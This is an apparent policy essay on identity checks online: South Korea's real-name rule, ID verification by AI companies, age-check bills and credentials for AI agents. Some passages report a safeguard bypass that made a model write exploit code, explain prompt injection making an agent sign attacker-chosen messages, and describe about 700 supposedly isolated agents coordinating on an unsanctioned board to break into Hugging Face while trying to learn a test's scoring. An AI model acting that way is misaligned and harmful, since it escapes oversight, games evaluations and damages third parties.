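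Other people have an accepted document that seems to belong to someone else. In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, which nearly 28,000 people answered, 68% had no identity document with both the name and the gender they preferred. Of those who had shown a document that did not match their appearance, 32% said that someone had harassed or attacked them, refused them service or told them to leave. The respondents volunteered, so these shares may not hold for all transgender Americans. The incidents mostly happened face to face, whereas an online check uses software to compare a photograph with a live picture. A person whose face has changed since the photograph may fail the check without knowing why or whom to ask.

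### The case for names

Anonymous abuse also drives people out of public life. Cho Jang-mi, a South Korean who broadcast games on YouTube and Twitch under the name Jammi, died by suicide in January 2022 after years of coordinated misogynistic abuse. A victim in her position needs the abuse to stop or, failing that, the names of the people responsible, and a free speech ruling that protects her attackers does little to help her.

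In October 2019, after the death of another celebrity, a South Korean poll found 69.5% in favour of real names on comments and 24% against. Jeong Wan, a law professor, cites it in Son and Jeong (2019), *인터넷 실명제*, a pair of opposing essays on the real-name system. He argues that asking people to sign what they write is gentler than letting them write anything and then prosecuting them. He would not match registration numbers, and would leave a separate board for people who insist on anonymity.

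Son Ji-won, a lawyer at Open Net, replies that the big portals already verify their members and still have plenty of abuse. She says only about one person in ten comments on news online, and few of those commenters are abusive, so a universal check records everyone's identity to reach a small minority. She says the idea that honest people should be willing to identify themselves resembles Hong Kong's ban on masks at protests.

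Jeong's argument is strongest when a known user has done identifiable harm, because a name lets the victim act. PSPD itself says that police with warrants got the data they needed, which supports this argument but also shows that investigators could identify people without a real-name rule. In 2014, two years after the rule ended, a ferry sank and killed about 300 people, most of them schoolchildren. An internet user wrote that the maritime police had kept private divers from helping, a claim PSPD says later proved true. Police traced the user, who went to prison for a year for defamation.

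The case also shows that officials can use identity records against their critics. PSPD reports that more than a thousand of the 9,417 indictments for insult in 2013 concerned insults to police officers. The same power to identify speakers would help a woman harassed by strangers, but an official who dislikes criticism can use it too and is likely to have better lawyers.

Some measures reduce abuse without adding names to comments. In 2020 Naver began to show each commenter's past comments to everyone, let users block individuals and improved its automatic filter. Between the start of the year and June, the number of comments it deleted for breaking its rules fell by 63.3%, while the total number of comments fell by 0.7%, according to Bu's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. These are the company's figures. Naver already verified its members, so the result may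 not carry over to a site that doesn't. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2023) found that publishing the histories reduced comments of every kind, including harmless ones.

A public history also weakens a pseudonym, as any repeated use does. It exposes the record of a whistleblower who has commented for years on local news as well as that of a habitual abuser.

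### Six questions for any identity requirement

The cases above suggest six things to ask about a rule that ties what people do to who they are.

1. Who holds the link to a name? The answer should include contractors, and the staff who handle appeals and failed checks.
2. Who can force it open? A court order is one way, but a company may also answer an informal request, and a hostile stranger may be able to trigger a demand for proof.
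3. How long does it last? A promise to delete the record is worth little if the law requires the company to keep it, or if the record contains a number that its owner can never change.
4. Who cannot comply? These people include those with no document, those with a foreign one, and those whose name or face no longer matches it.
5. Does lacking proof count against someone? A person without it may lose one feature, lose the whole service, or come under suspicion for having something to hide.
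6. Does the check stop the harm it is aimed at? The people it is meant to catch may be able to borrow an identity or move to a service that does not ask.

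## Identity checks for access to AI models

Identity checks on AI models attach names to what people ask in private, whereas South Korea's rule attached names to what they published. The idea came from banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks and reached AI companies through businesses that rent out computing power.

### From cloud computing to chatbots

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out this computing power to check who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers. American export controls could stop a foreign buyer from importing chips, but not from renting the same chips over the internet. A provider can also cut off a customer's access at any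 time, which nobody can do once a chip has been sold.

Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust to cover developers of the most advanced models and few others. Almost all customers above it would be companies rather than people who need anonymity, such as witnesses in hiding, so this version of KYC would reduce anonymity very little.

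In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a wider rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. But a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information, and the same difficulty later led to the shutdown of two AI models.

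Developers then began checking the people who use finished models. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organization" status for businesses that wanted its most advanced models through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. Someone at the business had to present a government ID, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a copy of a government ID, and tells them that it can't make exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

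Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started its own checks in April 2026 through Persona, the identity company that Discord had also used. At first it checked only individuals, who could use a phone or a webcam. It later added checks on businesses and told users to have a phone ready.

Anthropic has not clearly said who must verify their identity. In June a spokesman said that new wording in the privacy policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, also mentions people who want "certain capabilities" and routine integrity checks. The policy lets the company ask for documents to enforce its terms or investigate fraud, abuse and security problems.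 The spokesman may have described current practice accurately, but the policy already allows Anthropic to check far more people.

### One check, step by step

If Anthropic flags a user's account and asks for proof of identity, the user must photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. They may also have to take a live selfie, so that someone with a stolen card can't pass as its owner. Someone verifying a business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. People who fail can try again, and those who run out of attempts can use a form to ask staff to review their case.

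| Step | Record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic flags the account | The flag, beside the user's conversations | Anthropic |
| The user photographs a document | Name, birth date, document number and portrait | Persona, and Anthropic staff can view it there |
| The user takes a selfie | Photo or video | Persona, on the same terms |
| Software measures the face | A template of its geometry | Anthropic's policy covers it, but its help page doesn't mention it |
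| The check ends | The result, such as whether the user is old enough | Anthropic |
| The user asks for help after failing | The form and anything sent with it | Anthropic |

The entry about the result comes from IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Illinois and some other US states protect face templates by law as biometric data. In *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Constantin (2026) worries most about the template. Like South Korea's registration numbers, it can't be replaced by its owner after a theft.

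Splitting the records between two companies protects users if a thief copies Anthropic's conversation logs, because Anthropic does not store the ID images on its own systems. It does little to protect them from an insider, since some Anthropic staff can open the images through Persona's platform when they review an appeal. A court can also order both companies to produce their records. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but does not give the period on its help page.

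Anthropic refuses digital identity documents, including the driving licences that some US states issue to people's phones. It also refuses photocopies, screenshots and temporary paper IDs. A card held up to a live camera is harder to fake than a picture on a screen, which is an obvious reason for the policy. But an electronic licence can be built to confirm one fact, such as being over 18, while a plastic card shows Persona the holder's name, portrait and document number whether or not the check needs them. A later section covers designs that prove a single fact. The refusal of paper documents also affects people who have just lost their wallet and refugees waiting for a permanent card.

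### Why providers want names

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models, a method called distillation. The accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may not have stood out. If an identity check had limited the companies to 1,000 accounts, each account would have needed 16,000 exchanges to collect as much, and would have been much easier to notice.

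An identity check also makes bans harder to evade. Someone banned for trying to write malicious software can open another account with a new email address in a minute, but getting another passport to pass the check takes longer.

The most persuasive reason for identity checks is that some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software, and a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask the same question about a pathogen. A provider that knows nothing about the person asking has to refuse both or help both. Anthropic's automatic filters for hacking block ambiguous requests and deliberately block many that are probably innocent. If a provider can establish that the request comes from the hospital, it can answer.

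Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026, had heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An organisation that defends a power grid has little need to be anonymous when it asks for such a tool, and little reason to object to being vetted.

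### The order that switched two models off

Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After hearing about their report, the government directed Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the release, to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

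Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said only that the company had to do this to ensure compliance. On 30 June, Anthropic explained that it had cut off its American customers as well because the order took effect at once and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic had an interest in presenting the order as unworkable, but the explanation is believable. Its checks were two months old and reached few users. They also would not have established whom the order covered, since an American driving licence does not show nationality. Even a passport would not always settle this, because US export law generally treats permanent residents and recognised refugees like citizens. To obey the order precisely, the company would have needed the immigration status of every user of the models.

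Anthropic would have needed the same information about people it never dealt with directly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, points out that employees can reach a model through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent without logging in to Claude. It suggests that companies map which foreign employees had direct or indirect access and record when they suspended it. An order to one provider could therefore lead thousands of employers to sort their staff by nationality.

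The legal basis was new too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three Commerce Department advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 had told cloud companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. If the department's new reading stands, it could apply to any company that offers advanced AI tools online.

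On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Vetting an organisation intrudes less on individuals than vetting each user, because employees can remain anonymous to the government, although it knows which organisations are on the list. Another AI developer announced the same day that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had told the government who they were.

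The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Before the return, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time, whoever the user is. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Identity checks on users had nothing to do with the return. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* had judged them unlikely to help, and an Anthropic employee had said publicly that the policy change was unrelated.

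The order would probably have achieved little even if Anthropic could have applied it perfectly. Anthropic tested several of its older models and three from competitors, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. But if the results are accurate, a foreign hacker locked out of Fable 5 could have got the same help from another model.

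### A name beside a private question

Anthropic promises not to share verification data beyond its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires it. Courts have already demanded records from chatbot companies. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI, which the New York Times and other publishers were suing over copyright, to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered people with no part in the dispute, including some who had deleted their chats so that nobody could read them. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, though removing names doesn't remove everything people reveal about themselves when asking for advice.

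Investigators can also start with a prompt and ask the AI company who typed it. In October 2025, Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes on what he described as the first known warrant of this kind. A suspect in a child abuse case had told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT, and American investigators asked OpenAI for details of the user who had entered them. Few people would object to that use, but the method works for any distinctive prompt, whatever the crime.

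The soldier who filmed the Papuan beating might ask a chatbot how to remove the location from a video, and what sentence a soldier gets for leaking one. If he uses a throwaway account, anyone who obtains the log learns that somebody asked, and may also get an email address, an internet address and perhaps a phone number to trace through other companies. He may have borrowed the phone, and if they find him he can say that someone else was typing. If he has passed an identity check, the same log leads to his passport and a dated picture of his face. The army could not simply order an American company to hand these over, so he would be in more danger with a provider based in Jakarta.

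An identity check adds less for people who pay by card, because their bank already knows who they are. It makes the most difference for people who use a free account and an email address that doesn't include their name. Many of them just want to avoid a subscription, but anyone with a strong reason to hide will also be among them.

Safeguards that judge requests rather than people also need records. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the filters, and it admits that this requirement has done it some harm with customers. A record of someone's questions and their verified name are more dangerous together than either is alone, and a provider that has both can be forced to hand over both for as long as it keeps them.

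Fear of this may be enough to change what people ask. South Koreans deleted old posts after a website began checking identities. A teenager worried about a pregnancy, or a civil servant thinking of reporting her minister, may likewise decide not to ask. The provider's figures on harm would not include either of them.

### Age checks for chatbots

American lawmakers want chatbot companies to check users' ages because some children have formed attachments to chatbots or hurt themselves after talking to them. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved one such bill on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

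The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), as Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, would have required users to open an account and prove their age before using almost any chatbot. A Senate committee narrowed this requirement to "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The amended bill would also bar minors from using them. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law took effect, until the owners proved they were adults, and repeat the check periodically. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation.

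The narrower scope exempts people who use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. However, one test for a companion is whether, in simulating such a relationship, it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A cautious company might decide that a general assistant qualifies once people start confiding in it. The conversations that people least want connected to their names would then trigger a check.

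The text the US Senate committee considered would let companies check age with an identity document. They could also use age information from a bank, an app store, or the company behind the user's phone or computer, as long as that information is based on a verified document. A self-declared birthday would not count. If the phone's maker confirms the age, the chatbot company doesn't need to see a passport, but the phone's maker may learn which chatbot its customer uses.

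The bill would also require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, and keep it no longer than "reasonably necessary". Companies could keep data to "maintain compliance", so one that fears a $250,000 penalty could decide it needs the records to show that it did the checks. The ban on sharing covers only the age data, not the conversations.

The House also passed a package of child-safety measures on 29 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The House Passes the KIDS Act*, 2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four more bills, including one that would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography sites, won its vote 15 to 13 but failed to advance because too few senators were present. None of these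 federal bills had become law by August.

South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down identity checks for ordinary speech, but American companies can't count on a similar ruling. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* notes that the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in 2025. That law concerned pornography, which states may keep from children. Most of what people discuss with chatbots is lawful for a 15-year-old to read, so a court might treat a chatbot law differently.

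State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by August, and their organisation, the Future of Privacy Forum, counted nearly 126 in 37 states by November. The August edition also listed 16 laws signed by governors in 15 states. Fourteen of these require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, which a company can do without knowing anything about the user. But Connecticut, Georgia and Washington also require hourly reminders for minors. A company needs some idea of which users are minors to send these, so such a law can push companies towards asking for passports even if it never mentions them.

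Critics disagree about what would work better. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a Washington technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, the EFF's Mullin (2026) objects to the parental controls in the Senate Commerce Committee's bill as well. A teenager who wants to ask about being gay may have more to fear from a parent who can see the account than from a company that has a copy of a passport.

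### Do checks stop the people they are meant for?

Banks have decades of discouraging experience with KYC. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for clients and are supposed to verify the clients' identities. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. A customer refused by a careful firm could keep writing to others until a careless one replied.

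The AI equivalent of the careless firm is a reseller. Many businesses buy access to a model to build their own products, and some resell the access itself. Anthropic's February report described networks that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying in with ordinary customers' requests. Checking the identity of whoever opens an account does not identify the end user unless every business in between also checks its customers.

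Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, compared the money that authorities recover from criminals with estimates of what criminals make. He concluded that the whole system, of which KYC is one part, affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than the authorities recover. The estimates of criminal income are rough, and measuring only recovered money leaves out criminals who never opened an account because the bank would have checked their identity. But even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be below 1%, which is a poor result.

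Identity checks on AI users also stop amateurs more reliably than professionals. A live selfie stops someone who has bought a scan of a stranger's passport, but not someone who pays a real person to hold up a real passport and then hand over the account. Suppose, for illustration, that renting a person costs $100. A teenager who wants to write a computer virus will probably give up. A company that needs 24,000 accounts would have to pay $2.4 million and recruit that many people, which a large AI developer might well consider cheap. The difference between these two buyers would remain at any plausible price.

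Checks therefore seem most useful against people who act alone and on impulse, and for limiting how many accounts an organised group can run. They are weakest against governments, which can issue genuine passports to their own agents. Egan and Heim's original targets, people training leading models, could not hide so easily, because they have to rent an enormous amount of computing power, and a false name does not conceal use on that scale.

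### Counting the people locked out

The value of an identity check depends heavily on how common misusers are among the people checked. Suppose a general chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 want to use it to do serious harm. Suppose also that a check stops 60% of these misusers, while the rest rent or steal an identity. The check also locks out 2% of honest users, who have no accepted document, fail the face comparison or refuse to take part. It would stop 600 misusers and exclude about 2 million honest people, roughly 3,300 of them for each misuser stopped.

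Now suppose the provider checks only people who want a high-risk tool, such as a model with fewer restrictions on hacking. The tool has 200,000 users, 500 of whom are misusers. The same check stops 300 of the misusers and excludes about 4,000 honest people, or 13 for each misuser stopped. This ratio is better than the general chatbot's only because misusers are more common, at one in 400 users instead of one in 100,000.

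If *p* is the share of users who are misusers, *s* the share of misusers the check stops and *f* the share of honest users it excludes, the check excludes *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p*) honest users for each misuser it stops. When misusers are rare, this figure rises about tenfold if they become ten times rarer. To offset that rise, a provider would have to cut *f* by about nine-tenths.

A third option, similar to what Anthropic says it does now, is to ask for documents only from accounts that the provider's filters flag for suspicious requests. Suppose the filters flag 50,000 of the 100 million accounts, including half of the 1,000 misusers.

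| Who has to pass the check | People checked | Misusers stopped | Honest people excluded | Excluded per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the general chatbot | 100 million | 600 | about 2 million | about 3,300 |
| Users of a high-risk tool | 200,000 | 300 | about 4,000 | about 13 |
| Flagged accounts on the chatbot | 50,000 | 300 | about 1,000 | about 3 |

Checking only flagged accounts looks best by this measure, and it leaves the fewest passports that could be stolen. But to flag suspicious requests, the provider's software has to examine everybody's conversations, and flagged users have to identify themselves just when the provider suspects them of something. People with good reasons for asking about unusual things, such as a journalist studying malware or a witness asking how to remove traces from a file, are more likely than others to be flagged. In the table, each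 of them counts as one excluded person, the same as someone who chose not to look for their passport.

These figures also give every stopped misuser equal weight. If a model could help one person cause a pandemic, excluding 2 million people from it might be justified, provided that the check would catch that person and they could not use another model instead. Someone planning an attack on that scale is likely to rent an identity, so the 60% could be much lower for the most dangerous misusers. If it fell to 10%, the check on the high-risk tool would stop 50 people and exclude about 80 people for each one stopped. That might still be justified to keep a dangerous tool from those 50, especially if the excluded people could keep using the ordinary version.

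## Identity for AI agents

An identity check lets a chatbot company know who its user is. When the model works as an agent, it also visits websites, writes to strangers and spends money. The people it reaches this way have never dealt with the user and may want to know whose agent it is.

Suppose a teacher in Central Papua uses an AI agent to help document abuses by soldiers. The agent searches a video site for public posts, saves copies before anyone deletes them, translates the captions and sends everything to an archive abroad. To the site, the agent's requests look much like those of a spammer's agent, or of an agent the army uses to find out who is posting.

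Websites have dealt with automated visitors for decades, but it is harder to work out who is responsible for an AI agent. Anyone can copy an agent in seconds and run a thousand copies, so blocking one achieves little. An agent may use ten services for one task and pass parts of the work to other agents, and each service sees only its own part. Agents also interpret their instructions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, contrasts this with ordinary software. Clicking a "buy" button shows clearly what a user wants, but a user who forwards a long email and writes "deal with this" leaves the agent to decide what they meant.

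### Software, permission and responsibility

An agent's credential can show which software is running, who gave it permission and for what, and which legal person is responsible for it. Designers often combine these, but a website rarely needs all of them.

Information about an agent may identify only the company that runs it, or it may identify a single running copy. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session, so that an investigator could tell which instance caused an incident and whom to contact. A key alone does not show that the program behind it has not changed. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues warn that an owner could build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model, so they propose repeatedly checking that the agent's behaviour matches its registered description.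 In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), Lin, Zhang and colleagues use a fingerprint of the agent's program as its identifier. The agent then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the running program matches the fingerprint, without revealing the code.

A teacher might permit her agent to search and copy public posts until Friday, but not to post or send messages. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can confirm an agent has permission without learning who gave it. Similarly, a cinema ticket shows that its holder may enter without showing who bought it. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is making a request shows very little about whether a service should allow it.

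The responsible person is the individual or organisation that answers for what an agent does. SpruceID, a company that builds identity software, wants every agent's credential to lead back to such a person (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026). The responsible person may not be the one who gave the agent permission. If an employee sends out an agent at work, a website can learn which company answers for it without learning the employee's name. But if a teacher uses an agent for documentation work she does alone, she is the responsible person, so the credential identifies her.

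### One request, step by step

The teacher first has to authorise her agent. She could give it her password, which has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If she does, the site can't tell her actions from the agent's.

South recommends OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may use your account on another. The teacher logs in to the video site, sees what the agent is asking to do, and approves it. The site then gives the agent a token, a signed string of text listing the permissions. South wants the token to include separate identifiers for the teacher and the agent. In an earlier design for "authenticated delegation", South and other colleagues used one token for the user, one for the agent and one for the permission that connects them.

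Lin and colleagues propose tying the teacher more closely to her agent. The agent would store a biometric template, such as one of her face, and work only for her. An approved institution would check her identity, and she could then prove that she had passed without revealing her name. The link between her registration and her agent would go on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can edit.

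Next, the agent sends a request. If a token works for anyone who has it, a thief who finds it in a log can use it. NIST points to standards that tie the token to a private key, which the agent uses to sign each request. But some agents operate an ordinary browser, clicking and typing as a person would, and bypass this system. Engineers are developing Web Bot Auth for these agents. The company that runs the agent signs the requests it sends to websites, and a site can check the signature regardless of the internet address the request comes from. The signature identifies the company but not the teacher. According to South, Cloudflare and Vercel, which provide services to many websites, are working on Web Bot Auth.

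The site checks that the signature is valid, that the token hasn't expired, and that the permissions cover this request. If the agent tries to post a comment, the site refuses. Checking gets harder if the agent passes the translation to a second agent. South says the second agent should get narrower permissions, and that the last service in the chain must be able to verify every link back to the user. Verifying the whole chain makes the record more reliable but also gives more services a way to trace the work to the teacher.

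Cancelling permission is harder too. With some kinds of token, an agent can make a more restricted copy for another agent without contacting the issuer. If the teacher changes her mind, there may be no quick way to cancel the copies. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, so that a forgotten copy can do little damage.

Finally, the site records the request, and the login service and the agent's provider may keep records as well. If the site's log identifies both the teacher and the agent, an investigator can tell which of them acted, which helps the teacher if the agent exceeds its instructions. But Flanagan points out that records of agents can reveal more than browsing history does. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip. An agent's instructions may show that the traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview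 that their employer doesn't know about. The teacher's instructions might be to find every video of soldiers beating people near a certain village.

### Standards written for the workplace

NIST has started a project to show organisations how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how to link agents to the people they act for and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The project's first stage covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Later stages might cover agents that individuals use.

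The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The August post by NIST's two specialists, which also draws on the responses, recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. It also warns that people who have to approve too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. The specialists consider consumer agents the harder problem, because a business has little control over an agent that a stranger sends to its website.

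Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that responses to a NIST consultation, including those from Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson, broadly supported giving AI agents unique, verifiable credentials. Some of these companies sell identity services, so they would benefit if credentials were required.

Linking agents to people takes away little anonymity at work, because an employer already knows its staff and has good reason to monitor software on its own systems. On the open web, the same design could let every site that the teacher's agent visits trace it to her. If software companies build for the workplace first, they may keep the same default settings for everyone else. The filmmaker in WITNESS's fictional scenario sent out a file with her name in it for this reason.

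### Choosing which actions to trace

A service can trace only some of an agent's actions. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified, lasting record of which agent acted. Their team includes people building China's national agent-identity system, which a later section covers. In their scheme, a service can choose never to ask an agent to prove its identity, or to ask once per session, on every call (a single request to the service), or on every message within a session.

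Suppose the teacher's agent connects to the video site 30 times in a month, runs 600 searches, and sends 12 messages asking people whether the archive may keep their videos. One of those people then reports a threatening message that seems to have come from the teacher's agent.

| Tracing | What the site can show about the threat | What the records reveal about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that points to a particular agent | Internet addresses and times, unconnected to an agent |
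| Per session | Her agent was connected at the time | The 30 evenings or nights when her agent worked |
| Per call | Her agent sent a message at that moment | Every village, victim and account it looked for |
| Per message | Whether her agent signed those exact words | The same, plus signed copies of what it wrote to witnesses |

Per-call tracing could clear a user whose agent is accused of sending a threat. If someone forged the threat, it won't have her agent's signature, and she can show this to the site or a court. With per-session tracing, the site knows only that her agent was connected, so she remains under suspicion. Per-call tracing also lets the site cut off an agent sooner, because a cancelled credential fails at the next call instead of at the next login.

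A valid signature on an agent's message doesn't show that the agent's user intended it. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may then sign whatever the attacker wants. In the system that He and colleagues describe, a helper agent can share its parent agent's key, so the evidence identifies the group of agents but not which one acted.

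Finer tracing also lets a site connect the teacher's searches to each other. Suppose 3,000 agents search for posts about Central Papua that month, and 60 of them look for one particular beating. Four of those 60 also look up a detainee whose arrest only his relatives and colleagues know about. Without an identifier, the site can't reliably match the three sets of searches. With per-call tracing, it has a list of four agents whose owners probably know the detainee. The army could start questioning people even if the site's records contained no names.

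He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which books one household's appointments reveals its owner through its actions, even if the identity system hides the owner's name. In their system an agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so a video site, a map service and a translation service could combine their records of it. Using a different identifier for each service would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for services to warn each other about an agent that cheats people.

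The service decides how closely to trace the agent's actions, and the teacher can only accept its choice or not use the service. A careful service would trace some actions more closely than others. For example, it could leave the 600 searches unrecorded and require signatures only on the 12 messages, since only those could frighten anyone.

### The case for a responsible party

Flanagan thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If she asks an agent to book a trip and the agent goes over her budget, somebody has to bear the cost. To decide who, people need to know which companies were involved, what she authorised and what the agent did.

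He and colleagues argue that after a fraud or a broken contract, the victim needs a reliable way to trace the agent's action to a particular legal person. Monitoring an anonymous agent, however closely, doesn't identify anyone to sue. A bad reputation may warn future customers but doesn't compensate the victim, and safeguards that block harmful actions sometimes fail.

This argument is persuasive for large losses. For small ones, a deposit could replace the name. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest deposits for unnamed parties, and Ramil and colleagues want owners to put up collateral for what their agents do. A shop could let an unnamed agent order $50 of goods against a $50 deposit, and neither side would need to go to court.

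Tracing an agent to a person can also identify the wrong person. He and colleagues expect criminals to pay, coerce or trick people into lending their identities. In the system they describe, someone who passes the identity check once can link any number of agents to that identity. The company imagined in the previous section, which had to rent 24,000 people's identities, would need to rent only one. A limit on agents per person would restore some of that cost, but it would also restrict honest people who use many agents.

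Governments want to identify their own AI agents too. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), intelligence official Doug Cossa said US agencies had no unified system for identifying them.

People who want agent credentials can also point to recent attacks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

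Agent credentials would probably not have prevented the break-in. A website that checks credentials can turn away agents that request access, but an agent that exploits a security flaw bypasses the check. The victims also didn't need an agent credential to find a responsible party, and by November California had sued OpenAI.

If each of the 1,200 agents had signed its commands with its own key, investigators might have worked out more easily which agent did what. OpenAI could also have sent all outgoing traffic through a gateway outside the agents' control that signed every request. Hugging Face would then have known whom to contact as soon as it noticed something odd. But a company with that much control over its outgoing traffic could simply have blocked the requests.

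*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, focuses on containing and monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting agents down and warning those affected. None of its ten practices is specifically about agent credentials. That emphasis seems right for this kind of incident, because the developer already knows the agents are its own.

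### When an agent can stay unidentified

The teacher's agent mostly reads posts that are visible without logging in. If people can read a page without giving a name, requiring a name from agents mainly burdens the people who rely on those agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose disability makes websites hard to use. A site needs to limit traffic, since a thousand agents can overload it, but it can slow down or charge heavy users without identifying them.

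South accepts that some interactions need no authentication but says high-security services should never allow anonymous access. The paper describes a possible two-tier web, in which sites admit agents they recognise and restrict the rest. This would push people who fear being identified into the restricted tier with spammers.

Some sites may want to identify agents for commercial reasons. Flanagan notes that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement. A site that loses money this way has a reason to block unknown agents even if they do no other damage.

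Reading public posts can cause harm. The army could use an agent to collect videos and work out who filmed them, which could put people in far more danger than an unauthorised purchase. But an army can easily get valid credentials for its agents, so a rule that only identified agents may read public posts would stop the teacher's agent and not the army's.

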